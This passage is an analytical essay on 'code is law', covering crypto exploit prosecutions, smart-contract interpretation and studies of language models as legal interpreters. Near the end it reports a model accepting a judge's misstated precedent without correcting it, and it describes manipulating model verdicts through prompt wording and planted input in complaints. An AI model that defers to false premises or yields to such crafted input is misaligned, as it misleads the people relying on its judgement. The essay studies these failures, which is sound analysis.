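Eisenberg announced on Twitter that he had used the protocol "as designed", even if its developers had not foreseen the consequences. Mango's token holders voted to let him keep about $47 million if he returned the rest, and to seek no criminal investigation. The vote did not bind prosecutors, and in April 2024 a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York described the case as the Justice Department's first about open-market manipulation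 of a cryptocurrency.

Judge Arun Subramanian set aside all three convictions in May 2025, for two unrelated reasons. The commodities convictions failed on venue, which has nothing to do with code. Prosecutors must try a crime in a district where at least part of it happened, and Subramanian found that they had not shown enough connection between Eisenberg's trades and southern New York. The Supreme Court held in 2023 that the government may retry a defendant after a mistake about venue, so the ruling leaves open whether the trades were manipulation and sets no precedent on that question. Manipulation is the charge that best fits what Eisenberg did, because prosecutors can prove it by showing that someone deliberately created an artificial price, without identifying a lie.

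Wire fraud requires a lie or a misleading statement, sent by electronic means to obtain money or property. Prosecutors argued that by pressing Mango's "borrow" button, Eisenberg gave the impression that his collateral was valuable. Subramanian disagreed and acquitted him on this count. In a passage quoted in DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, he wrote that the platform "automatically measured the actual value of his collateral", so Eisenberg had not misrepresented anything.

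The reasoning works only if "actual value" means the latest market price. A human lender might well have meant something else by the term. But a human lender could also have asked Eisenberg about the price, and an evasive reply would have given prosecutors the false statement they needed. Eisenberg didn't have to answer any questions to borrow through Mango's program, so he had no occasion to lie.

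The government has appealed. In a brief filed on 22 December 2025, prosecutors argued that the ordinary meaning of "borrow" includes an intention to repay. They also cited Mango's user guide, which told borrowers to pay interest and keep their accounts solvent until they repaid the loan. According to DL News, they warned that the acquittal "would unsettle traditional understandings of fraud". The appeals court had apparently not ruled by mid-November 2026. If it accepts the argument about the guide, Eisenberg's guilt will depend partly on English text that had no effect on how the program ran.

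Prosecutors have similar trouble in markets that involve no smart contracts. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) discusses the Eisenberg ruling as one of three recent decisions of this kind. When someone manipulates a market only by trading, there may be no false statement, so prosecutors look for an implied one or argue that the trader owed the other side a duty. This makes it less likely that Eisenberg won because judges treat code specially.

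### Two zeros that nobody checked

The brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno sent false data, and the judge in their case had to decide whether that mattered. They targeted "sandwich bots", programs that look for a large pending purchase on Ethereum, buy the same token just before it, and sell once the purchase has pushed the price up.

The brothers baited the bots with purchases of their own and then replaced the bait at the last moment. Suppose an exchange pool holds 1,000 tokens and $1,000, and sets prices by keeping the product of the two balances constant. Ignoring fees:

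| Step | What the bot expects | What happens instead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bot pays $1,000 for 500 tokens | The same |
| 2 | The bait order buys 100 tokens for $500 | The brothers sell 500 tokens of their own for $1,000 |
| 3 | The bot sells its 500 tokens for $1,389 | The bot has 500 tokens, which it could sell for $333 |
| Bot's result | Gains $389 | Loses $667 |

Without the bot's purchase, the brothers could have sold their 500 tokens for only $333, so their gain equals the bot's loss. The real pools were more lopsided. In an example from the trial, a bot exchanged $2.3 million for Shiba Inu tokens worth $8.25.

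To make the switch, they had to see the bots' trades before those trades became final. Ethereum adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds, and a different validator proposes each one. Most validators use MEV-Boost, a program that leaves the ordering of transactions to specialists called builders. A builder sends its finished block to a relay, which at first shows the validator only a summary called the header. The validator commits to the block by signing the header, and the relay then releases the contents. This is meant to stop the validator from reading the trades and rearranging them.

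The brothers got round this in April 2023 (Chowdhary 2026, *Why the Falsified Fields Didn't Matter*). They placed eight bait transactions, and their own validator signed a header in which two important fields contained only zeros. The relay's software did not check those fields, so it released the contents. The brothers then put in their own transactions and made about $25 million in 12 seconds.

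Prosecutors charged the brothers mainly with wire fraud and a conspiracy to launder the proceeds. Part of the government's theory was that they had posed as an "honest validator", a phrase that also appears in Ethereum's technical specification. Coin Center (2025), a cryptocurrency policy group, filed a brief against this theory. Its executive director, Peter Van Valkenburgh, worried that the government could use the theory to impose its own code of conduct on validators. His worry is reasonable because a technical specification describes how software should behave, and most people who run validators have never promised anyone that they would follow it. But MEV-Boost could not work if validators routinely did what the brothers did.

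The trial ended in November 2025 without a verdict because the jury was still deadlocked after 18 days in court (Okoth, 2025). The brothers then asked Judge Jessica Clarke to acquit them on the evidence. The DeFi Education Fund (2025), an advocacy group for blockchain-based finance, supported their request.

Clarke did so on 16 November 2026. A false statement supports a wire fraud conviction only if it is "material", meaning it could influence the person or system receiving it. She found that the zeros "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient", because the relay never read them. According to *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026), she accepted that the scheme "may have frustrated the spirit of MEV-Boost's 'design'", but said this did not make it fraud. She compared the case with Eisenberg's.

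Oddly, the brothers went free because the relay's programmers had left out a check. If the relay had checked the fields, it would have rejected the header and the brothers would have made nothing. If it had used the fields for some purpose and the brothers had filled them with convincing false values, Clarke's reason for calling the falsehood immaterial would no longer have applied.

The distinction is less arbitrary than it sounds. Someone who waves a forged pass at a sleeping guard has not deceived the guard but may well be trespassing. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* quotes Clarke making much the same reservation, that the question was not whether the conduct was "right or moral, or even whether it violated uncharged crimes".

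Her decision is probably final, unlike Subramanian's. When a judge acquits someone a jury has convicted, an appeals court can restore the verdict without a new trial. The Peraire-Buenos' jury deadlocked, and the Supreme Court held in 1977 that the government can't appeal an acquittal that follows a hung jury.

### The Uranium trial

In October 2026 another Manhattan jury convicted Jonathan Spalletta, a cybersecurity consultant from Maryland, over the theft from Uranium Finance. The exchange's developers had changed a constant in two places but not in the third. Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist* reports that the jury took about two hours to find him guilty of fraud and money laundering.

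His lawyers made a version of the "code is law" argument. They first told the judge that the charges were faulty because he had done nothing malicious with the exchange's code (Law360's *No Hack Involved In Alleged $53M Crypto Heist, Judge Hears*). At the end of the trial, they attacked the computer fraud charge by arguing that the exchange had suffered no "damage". Law360's *Uranium Heist Didn't 'Damage' Crypto Exchange, Jury Hears* describes that charge as the linchpin of the case.

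Computer fraud resembles trespass or vandalism more than lying. One part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes a person who sends a command to a computer and so "intentionally causes damage without authorization", whether or not anyone was deceived. The Act defines damage as an impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information.

The defence had a reasonable point about damage, because after the theft Uranium's program was still exactly as its developers had written it, and the ledger accurately recorded who held the tokens. A prosecutor could answer that the pools existed for trading and that emptying them made the system useless. The defence's argument about authorisation is weaker. The contract accepted the swaps, but someone who finds that a cash machine pays out a hundred times the amount requested does not normally think the bank has authorised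 the payment.

Since juries don't explain their verdicts, the conviction shows only that twelve people quickly found the elements proved. A judge could still disagree with them, as Subramanian did with Eisenberg's jury 13 months after its verdict. In an earlier computer fraud case, Shakeeb Ahmed, a security engineer, pleaded guilty in 2023 to attacking two blockchain services and received a three-year sentence. He had fed one of them false price data, which its program used. Because he pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide whether this was a crime.

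### Why the results differ

The outcomes follow from what each charge required:

| Defendant | Charge | Disputed element | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenberg | Commodities fraud and manipulation | Whether the crime happened in the district | Convictions set aside, with no ruling on whether the trades were lawful |
| Eisenberg | Wire fraud | A false statement | Judge acquitted after a guilty verdict; the government appealed |
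| Peraire-Buenos | Wire fraud | A false statement that mattered | Judge acquitted after a hung jury |
| Spalletta | Computer fraud | Damage to a computer without authorisation | Jury convicted |

Different charges might have changed some of these results. The Peraire-Buenos obtained information that the relay was supposed to withhold until they had properly committed to the block, which at least resembles unauthorised access to a computer. Convicting Eisenberg of damaging Mango's computers would be harder, since he mainly bought tokens elsewhere and Mango's program recorded their price correctly. These are guesses, as no court has ruled on either question.

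Neither judge in the two acquittals held that whatever the code permits is lawful. Supporters of "code is law" can still take some comfort from the rulings, because both judges declined to invent rules for platforms that had not written any. Clarke called Ethereum a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". This remark even counts against "code is law", because terms of use are written in ordinary language, and if such terms could have changed the result, the code was never the only source of the parties' obligations. An exchange might get a good deal of protection from a sentence requiring borrowers to confirm that they have not manipulated the price of their collateral, since anyone who confirmed this after doing what Eisenberg did would have made a false statement.

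Criminal cases are also a poor guide to who should keep the money. Judges tend to read criminal statutes narrowly, partly out of fairness to the accused, as Hart noted. A civil court can order repayment on weaker evidence and without proof of a crime. Mango Labs, a company behind the exchange, sued Eisenberg in January 2023 for the $47 million he had kept, arguing that its side had agreed to the deal under duress.

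### Code that nobody owns

A US appeals court also refused to extend a statute beyond its wording in a civil case. In August 2022 the Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency has come from, because North Korean hackers had laundered hundreds of millions of dollars through it. The sanctions made it illegal for Americans to use the service, and six users sued.

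The Treasury had relied on a 1977 statute that lets the president block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Fifth Circuit held that Tornado Cash's unchangeable contracts are not property. Property is something a person can own, and owners can normally keep others out. Tornado Cash's developers had given up control of these contracts in 2020, so no one could stop anybody, including the North Koreans, from using them.

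The Treasury also pointed to its own regulations, which count contracts and services as property. The court held that a "smart contract" of this kind was not a contract under the statute, because a contract needs at least two parties and this code has nobody to make or keep a promise. It also rejected the argument that the code was a service, because a service involves somebody's effort and the code is only a tool that people use.

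Judge Don Willett, who wrote the opinion, admitted that leaving such technology beyond the reach of sanctions has real drawbacks, but he thought Congress should deal with them by amending the law. A judge who gave more weight to the statute's purpose of depriving hostile foreigners of resources could easily have ruled for the government. The Supreme Court also followed the statutory text in *Stanley*, the retired firefighter's case.

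The users won in this case because nobody could override the code, and the court's reasoning does not extend to contracts that somebody can still change. Pause keys and upgrade powers, which make a contract safer for its users, therefore also make it easier for a government to treat the contract as someone's property. The Treasury lifted its sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025.

### When two programs trade by mistake

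Under a long-standing doctrine, a civil court may set aside a contract if one party made a fundamental mistake about its terms and the other knew this and took advantage. The doctrine depends on what the parties believed and knew, but in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court had to apply it to trades between computer programs.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, where B2C2 traded using an automated program. On 19 April 2017, after an oversight in updating Quoine's systems, the exchange stopped receiving outside prices and most of the usual offers disappeared. Quoine's software then wrongly classified some customers who had borrowed to trade as having too little collateral, and began buying ether on their behalf at the best price available. B2C2's program, lacking enough offers to calculate a normal price, had fallen back on a preset price of about 10 bitcoin per ether, when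 the market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether this way for 3,092 bitcoin. At the market rate, it would have received about 12. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades. B2C2 sued because completed trades were irreversible under Quoine's terms.

The court ruled for B2C2 by four to one. The majority observed that the programs were deterministic, meaning that they always gave the same output for the same input, so it considered what their programmer knew. It asked whether B2C2's programmer, when he wrote the fallback price, knew or believed that anyone who accepted it would do so by mistake, and meant to profit from that. He had chosen the price as a precaution for times when the program lacked data, and had not expected a failure like this one. The majority also thought the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would behave, not about a term of the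 contract.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought the court should ask how a reasonable trader would have reacted on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, since nobody knowingly pays 250 times the market price. He therefore thought Quoine was entitled to reverse the trades.

The two approaches differ over when to interpret. The majority relied on what a programmer had in mind beforehand, which makes results predictable but gives a windfall to whoever happened not to think of the problem. Mance let someone judge the actual case with the facts in view, much as Fuller's judge would. His approach looks fairer in this dispute, where the error was glaring. It might be less attractive if the price had been only twice the usual figure, since traders need to know which deals will stand.

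Even the majority's rule would not protect most exploiters. Someone who writes a program to exploit Uranium's leftover constant knows about the mistake while writing the code. The rule protects people like B2C2's programmer, who profit from an error they did not foresee.

### The reasonable coder

A mistake can release a party from a contract, but a court must often first decide what the contract means. When the terms are in code, it must also decide whose reading of the code counts. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on law reform, considered this question in its 2021 advice on smart legal contracts and concluded that English contract law could be applied to them without new legislation.

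English judges ordinarily ask what a contract's words would mean to a reasonable person with the background knowledge available to the parties. For terms in code, the Commission proposed asking what they would mean to a "reasonable coder", a reasonable person who knows and understands code. A judge who can't read code would hear from experts, as judges already do about engineering or a foreign language.

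The important choice is to distinguish the code's meaning from what the computer did. If the code meant whatever the computer did, nobody could ever say that a coded contract had gone wrong, just as nobody can say the scorer is wrong in Hart's game of "scorer's discretion". The reasonable coder can notice when the machine has not followed the instructions, for example because of a fault in the compiler.

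It is less clear how far the reasonable coder may go in correcting code when the machine has carried out bad instructions exactly as written. English judges can correct an obvious mistake in a written contract if it is clear both that the wording is wrong and what the parties must have meant. A reasonable coder would very likely recognise such a mistake in Uranium's check, but would see no mistake in Beanstalk's voting rule, because the problem lies in something the rule doesn't mention.

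So the test probably helps with many coding errors but few specification gaps. Parties can improve their chances by writing a plain-language version alongside the code, as the Commission encouraged, and stating which prevails if the two conflict. The DAO's investors had agreed that the code prevailed. Under English law, that clause would have given the attacker a reasonable argument, but a court would still have had to decide what the code meant.

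### What a program means

Defendants who claim to have done only what the code allowed assume that everyone can tell what it allows, which Grimmelmann doubts in *All smart contracts are ambiguous*. He accepts that a programming language can fix a program's meaning far more tightly than English fixes the meaning of a clause. But people have to agree on the language, as with the two versions of Python, and on a blockchain they keep agreeing by continuing to run compatible software. His main example is The DAO. After the hard fork, the same contract had one effect on Ethereum and another on Ethereum Classic, and no one could tell from the code which effect was correct.

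That sort of ambiguity rarely matters, since users almost never disagree about how the network should run a program. Another of his arguments is more relevant to ordinary exploits. In *The Structure and Legal Interpretation of Computer Programs* (2023), Grimmelmann distinguishes three things a person might mean by what a program does. They might mean what happened when a particular computer ran it, what would happen if a computer ran it correctly, following the rules of the language, or what would happen if a computer ran it correctly and the program had no bugs.

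In the Uranium case, the first two senses of "what the code allows" give the same result, because the contract released the tokens and the language's rules required it to. Only the program without its bug, the last sense, would not have released them. Spalletta's defence therefore depended on the jury accepting one of the first two senses. Most customers presumably had the last one in mind when they deposited their money, because they were relying on the exchange to work.

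The last sense is a reasonable one to choose. A shopper who buys accounting software that adds wrongly will complain that it is faulty, and the seller can't reply that it adds exactly as written. But to call something a bug, a judge has to determine what the program was supposed to do, and the code alone may not show that. The intended behavior was easy to determine for Uranium, whose developers had copied a well-known exchange, but would be much harder to determine for Balancer, whose developers knew about the rounding and accepted it.

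## Language models as interpreters of legal rules

To decide what a program was supposed to do, someone has to look beyond its code, and until recently only a person could do that. A language model can now take a rule in ordinary English, a statement of its purpose and an account of what happened, and return a decision with reasons. The function that defeated the programmer of the park rule therefore takes one line:

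```
def exclusion_defeats_purpose(x):
    return ask_model(rule, purpose, description_of(x))
```

A model given the facts of Fuller's railway station can consider that the snoring man was waiting for a delayed train, even though nobody wrote a condition about trains. The argument from purpose was about finite lists of conditions, and this function contains no such list. But the rule is no longer hardcoded, because the model interprets it again in each case.

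### What a model gives up

A developer can freeze a model and set it to give the same answer to the same text. Park keepers will still describe the same object differently, for example as a "child's toy car" or a "battery-powered vehicle", and the answer may depend on the description. A smart contract could use such answers only through an oracle, and the parties would have to trust whoever ran the model.

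Developers also cannot prove that a language model will apply a legal rule as intended. The property that would have saved Uranium Finance can be written in one line, so a tool could check it for every possible swap, but nobody can write "do not fine people the rule was never meant to catch" as a formula. Developers can only test the model on examples, which will not include cases nobody thought of.

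The late-fee program charges 50 dollars because `paid_at` is later than the deadline, and anyone who can read code can confirm that. A language model can explain its answer, but the explanation may not describe what produced the answer. Eric Posner, a law professor, called this an obstacle to AI judges in an April 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* Human judges have the same weakness to some degree, since their published reasons may not be their real ones. An appeal court can review both kinds of decision the same way, by asking whether the stated reasons support the result.

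### Precedent and sympathy

A model that can weigh more than the text may not do so. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The appeal came in four versions, with a sympathetic or unsympathetic defendant and a lower-court decision that either followed precedent or departed from it. Sympathy affected the judges' decisions more than precedent did, while precedent had the larger effect on GPT-4o, as it had on law students.

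Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, for instance by asking it to predict how a panel would rule or telling it to consider sympathy, but none of these attempts worked. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the model Claude drafted and Posner and Saran edited, reports that GPT-4o would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant.

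A follow-up study tested newer models, including GPT-5, on which state's law governs a car accident. Some versions of the case supplied a fixed rule for choosing the state, and others a flexible standard. Human judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models made no mistakes, according to the University of Chicago Law School. But perfect consistency may not be a merit when applying a flexible standard, and some of the judges' "errors" may have been legitimate uses of discretion.

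These experiments provide less evidence about purpose than they seem to, because sympathy for a defendant is not the purpose of a rule. A judge who ignores a war criminal's good character may still be serving the law's purpose. Neither experiment tested whether a model would fine the sleeping passenger.

Other evidence points the opposite way. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested how five openly available models judged whether chatbot replies complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's written principles for Claude. The models judged the replies both without instructions on how to read the rules and when told to read them narrowly, roughly as a textualist would, or broadly, in light of their purpose. Where the narrow and broad readings gave opposite results, the uninstructed answer usually matched the broad one.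 The contrast with GPT-4o may be because the war crimes appeal came with precedents to follow, whereas He and colleagues' rules were often vague principles such as "minimize existential risks for humanity".

### Recovering a hidden clause

Most tests of interpretation lack an agreed right answer. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. They also doubt that any experiment could prove a model's legal readings correct, because nobody has an independent record of what a text legally means.

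Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, found a way to create such a record for contracts. They took real agreements, hid one clause in each, and asked readers to predict what it provided. In one, an agency had booked a musician who cancelled the concert after a fall, and readers had to say whether the agency was still owed its commission. Under the hidden clause, it was, unless its own gross negligence had prevented the concert. Each question had four possible answers, and the main experiment used three contracts.

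| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| 465 members of the public | 55% |
| 48 lawyers and judges | 59% |
| Six models, with the rest of the contract | 88% |
| Six models, with only the contract's title | 68% |
| Six models, with the contract rewritten to favour the other side | 60% |

The models came from the first half of 2026 or shortly before. Claude Opus 4.6 got every main question right, and the weakest model, GLM 5.1, got 70% of them right. On a further 119 commercial contracts, mostly filed in 2026, the six models averaged 87%. Nearly all of those contracts were too recent to be in the training data of the two models with public cut-off dates.

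This is strong evidence that a model can often work out what people agreed from the rest of what they wrote. But a score of 68% without the contract means much of the success came from knowing what such contracts usually contain. In the larger set, the models were right 94% of the time when the hidden clause matched the usual legal or market term, and 60% when it reversed that term. People who have agreed on something unusual most need an interpreter to read their contract closely.

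The models could also get details wrong when their conclusion was right. One contract concerned a tea company that had forecast a need for extra bottles and then refused to take them. In 84 runs, the models correctly concluded that the company had to pay, but they never identified the right price. In 81 of those runs, they chose the price listed in the contract's first section, even though the hidden clause had replaced that price.

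A clause that a researcher has hidden still exists, but if a landlord and tenant left "reasonable" undefined because they disagreed about it, there is no agreed meaning to recover. Arbel and Hoffman accept that their argument may not cover deliberate disagreement.

### The same question in other words

Critics' main practical objection is that a model's answer depends on how the question is worded. In a 2025 paper, the law professor Jonathan Choi called models' legal judgements "highly sensitive to prompt phrasing, output processing methods, and choice of model" (quoted by Arbel and Hoffman). Brandon Waldon and colleagues likewise warn against accepting a model's answer about what a legal text means without checking it.

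*An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) describes an experiment in which language models did about as well as judges at predicting the meaning that most people would give a disputed phrase. It also describes other research, which found that the models' answers depended so much on the exact wording of the question that a user could easily manipulate them.

Suppose a model gives the answer a lawyer wants under only one in five reasonable phrasings of a question. If the answers are independent across phrasings, a lawyer who tries ten has an 89% chance of getting that answer at least once (1 − 0.8^10), and can show the court only that one. A court could require that the phrasings be chosen beforehand and that every answer be reported.

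The choice of model also matters. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* draws on a 2025 study of how models differ over breach of contract, and concludes that choosing a model is now "an exercise of legal judgment". Rizner works for a company that sells legal AI, but this conclusion does little to promote its product. Parties who agree to let "an AI" interpret their contract leave much undecided until they specify which model to use.

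He and colleagues tried to reduce such disagreement by giving models the methods that lawyers use. Without instructions, at least one of their five models disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations for 20 of the 56 rules. They measured disagreement by entropy:

```
entropy = - sum of (p x log p) over the possible answers
p = share of the models that gave that answer
```

With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 0 if all five models agree, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 0.97 if they split three to two. For the five most disputed rules, He and colleagues told every model to use the same method, such as a narrow reading, a broad reading or one of ten traditional maxims. On all five rules, the models disagreed most, or nearly most, when the method was left open.

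However, models can agree on a reading and still be wrong. Five models told to read a rule narrowly might all conclude that the sleeping passenger should be fined, so somebody still has to choose between the narrow and the broad reading.

Newer models still have this problem. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in November 2026, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, but not the strongest then available. The models judged 500 conversations against 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published rules for its own models, seeing the rules one at a time and then all together. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Haiku judged that this broke the rule against giving regulated advice when it saw only that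 rule, but found no violation when it saw all 57.

For 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the model, verdicts changed significantly when the rule was presented with other rules instead of alone, almost always becoming more lenient. One of these rules forbids a chatbot from exploiting loopholes by requiring it to respect both the letter and the spirit of its instructions. The models were less likely to object to violations of this rule when it was presented with others.

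Liao and colleagues also compared each model's verdict on the whole set of rules with its verdicts on the separate rules, counting the set as broken if any one rule was. The two conflicted in roughly 10 to 30% of conversations with two rules, and in 40 to 80% with all 57. Part of that rise may occur because more rules give a model more chances to report a false breach. If a model had an independent 2% chance of wrongly reporting a breach of each rule, it would report at least one false breach in 4% of conversations with two rules and 68% with 57. So when a model reports a breach of a separate rule but not of the whole set, its verdict on the whole set may be correct.

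Lawyers also read each provision in light of the provisions around it, so some change in meaning is proper. But lawyers do this openly and can argue about it. Liao and colleagues had the models go through every rule in turn, which helped three models and made two worse. Training worked better, but when the verdict on the whole set conflicted with the separate verdicts, the trainers had to decide which to change.

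### Models in judges' chambers

Judges have begun using language models. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), the parties to a US appeal disputed whether an insurance policy that covered "landscaping" covered installing an in-ground trampoline. Judge Kevin Newsom wrote a separate opinion disclosing that he had asked a language model about this. He found its answer helpful and suggested that judges consider using models to investigate the ordinary meaning of words. The court decided the case on another ground, so the model's answer did not affect who won.

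Ho and Martin report that more than 60% of 112 federal judges surveyed had used at least one AI tool in their work by 2026, though only 22% used one weekly or daily. About 20% banned AI in their chambers, 18% discouraged it, and nearly a quarter had no official policy. Unpublished interim guidance for the federal courts, issued in July 2025, cautions judges against delegating core judicial functions. California lets each of its courts decide whether to prohibit generative AI in chambers.

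There are good reasons for this caution. Two federal judges have admitted that their staff used AI to draft orders containing invented material, and one of those orders attributed made-up quotations to the defendants. Ho and Martin also ran a test based on the TikTok litigation, in which a model answered questions from the bench. When a question misstated an important precedent, the model accepted the false version and reasoned from it instead of correcting the judge, as a good advocate would have done.

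Ho and Martin, however, report that the best model now scores nearly 89% on LegalBench, a large set of legal reasoning tasks. In a blind comparison, contract law professors preferred AI answers to those of other professors about 75% of the time. Many of the failures that critics cite come from older or weaker products, though the TikTok test is from 2026.

Most courts that use models keep a human judge in charge. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examines an arrangement in which a model helps write the judgment, while the judge controls the decision and remains responsible for it. Private arbitration may go further, because the parties can agree to almost any procedure. The American Arbitration Association already has an AI-driven platform. *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (2025) promotes automated arbitration as predictable, efficient and very cheap,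 though its authors built the system they are promoting.

### Is a correct answer enough?

The case for relying on accuracy is strongest where a dispute would otherwise never reach a judge, as with most 50-dollar late fees. For a few cents, a model could read the lease and the tenant's explanation, which could serve the tenant better than a fixed program or no hearing. If the model makes fewer mistakes than the people available to decide the dispute, Schauer's comparison of whole procedures favours using it.

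Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that accurate prediction would not be enough. Even a system that perfectly predicted a good judge's decisions would derive them from correlations among features such as syntax patterns in legal texts. The losing party would learn how a good judge would have ruled, but the prediction would not rest on the judge's reasons. In his lecture, Posner raised a related worry about evenly balanced cases, saying he would rather have a person "flip the coin so we can argue about it".

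Posner's remark fits Hart's point about the toy car. Where the law contains no answer yet, a model's answer can't be right or wrong. Ho and Martin add that a model's answers partly reflect its developer's undisclosed choices about training. A judge who treats the model as a neutral dictionary may give a company some power over what the law means, much as legislators give programmers that power by writing vague statutes.

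*What is it like to be a Judge* objects that a developer may retrain or replace a model before anyone hears the appeal, so the model that made the decision is no longer there to answer for it. This seems less serious for appeals, because human judges also retire and an appeal court reviews the record and the written reasons without needing the original judge. It seems more serious for people who arrange their affairs around a model's readings, because they need the model to last. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that contracts include a "Choice of Model" clause naming the model to consult in a dispute. A ten-year lease could easily outlive the model it names, unless the parties choose a model whose files they can keep.

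Arbel and Hoffman would keep judges and let each side submit a model's predictions as evidence, which the other side could challenge and the judge could reject. This keeps someone accountable, provided that the judge examines the evidence more closely than Michigan's staff apparently examined computer-generated accusations of fraud.

### Passing on the hard cases

A hybrid system would use code to decide the clear cases and pass the rest to a model or a person. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose something like this for contracts that govern AI agents. A program would evaluate some clauses mechanically, others would require an assessment of meaning, and some decisions would go to a person. They list empirical validation as an open question. Heydari and Leowald want their combination of model and proof checker to mark every point where it used judgement,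 so that a reviewer knows what to contest.

These designs depend on recognising which cases are clear. If programmers list the doubtful cases beforehand, the sleeping passenger will still be fined, because a sleep detector's output gives no sign that his case is doubtful.

Another method is to ask several models and trust them only when they agree. Arbel and Hoffman's results show roughly how well this might work. On the 119 commercial contracts, all six models gave the right answer 87 times and the same wrong answer twice. A system that accepted only unanimous answers would have referred the other 30 contracts to a person and decided 89, with an error rate of about 2% and nothing to flag the two errors.

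Models make similar mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right than it appears. All six were wrong about the same five of the 119 contracts. If each model had erred independently 13% of the time, the chance of all six being wrong about even one contract would have been less than one in a thousand.

Referring such cases to a person may not improve accuracy much either. On the 30 contracts where the models disagreed, their individual answers were right about 57% of the time. Lawyers scored 59% in the main experiment, on different and perhaps easier contracts. The better reason for referral is that someone with authority should make the choice.

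The methods of He and colleagues suggest a test closer to Fuller's account of easy cases. A model could apply the rule twice, once narrowly and once in light of its purpose, and refer the case to a person if the results differ. An ordinary car in the park breaks the rule on both readings, so the gate stays shut. The sleeping passenger breaks the rule on the narrow reading but not in light of its purpose, so a person decides his case. Researchers would need to test this on real cases, and a model would have to examine every case, including those that code could have decided alone.

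Even a good filter would send people mostly routine cases. Suppose that 1,000 of a million cases are unclear, and that the filter catches 95% of them but also refers 1% of the clear ones:

| | Referred to a person | Decided automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear cases | 950 | 50 |
| Clear cases | 9,990 | 989,010 |

Officials would see more than ten clear cases for every unclear one, and might start approving all of them without much thought. A stricter filter would send officials fewer clear cases but miss more of the unclear ones.

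People will also learn what triggers a referral. Wiles points out that legal software must accept testimony and descriptions of evidence, sometimes from people who want to break the system. Wiles compares this to a number plate that a toll-road computer reads as a command to wipe its database. A landlord who knows that a model screens complaints could describe a tenant's hospital stay as "tenant unavailable", which would make the case look routine.

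The person affected is often best placed to notice such an omission. The late-fee program could tell the tenant about the charge, wait a week before collecting it, and pass any objection to a model and then, if the tenant is still dissatisfied, to a person. Most tenants who forgot the rent would probably pay, so the code would still handle most cases. But some people with good objections won't raise them, because they are ill or don't understand the notice, and Robodebt treated such silence as proof of a debt.
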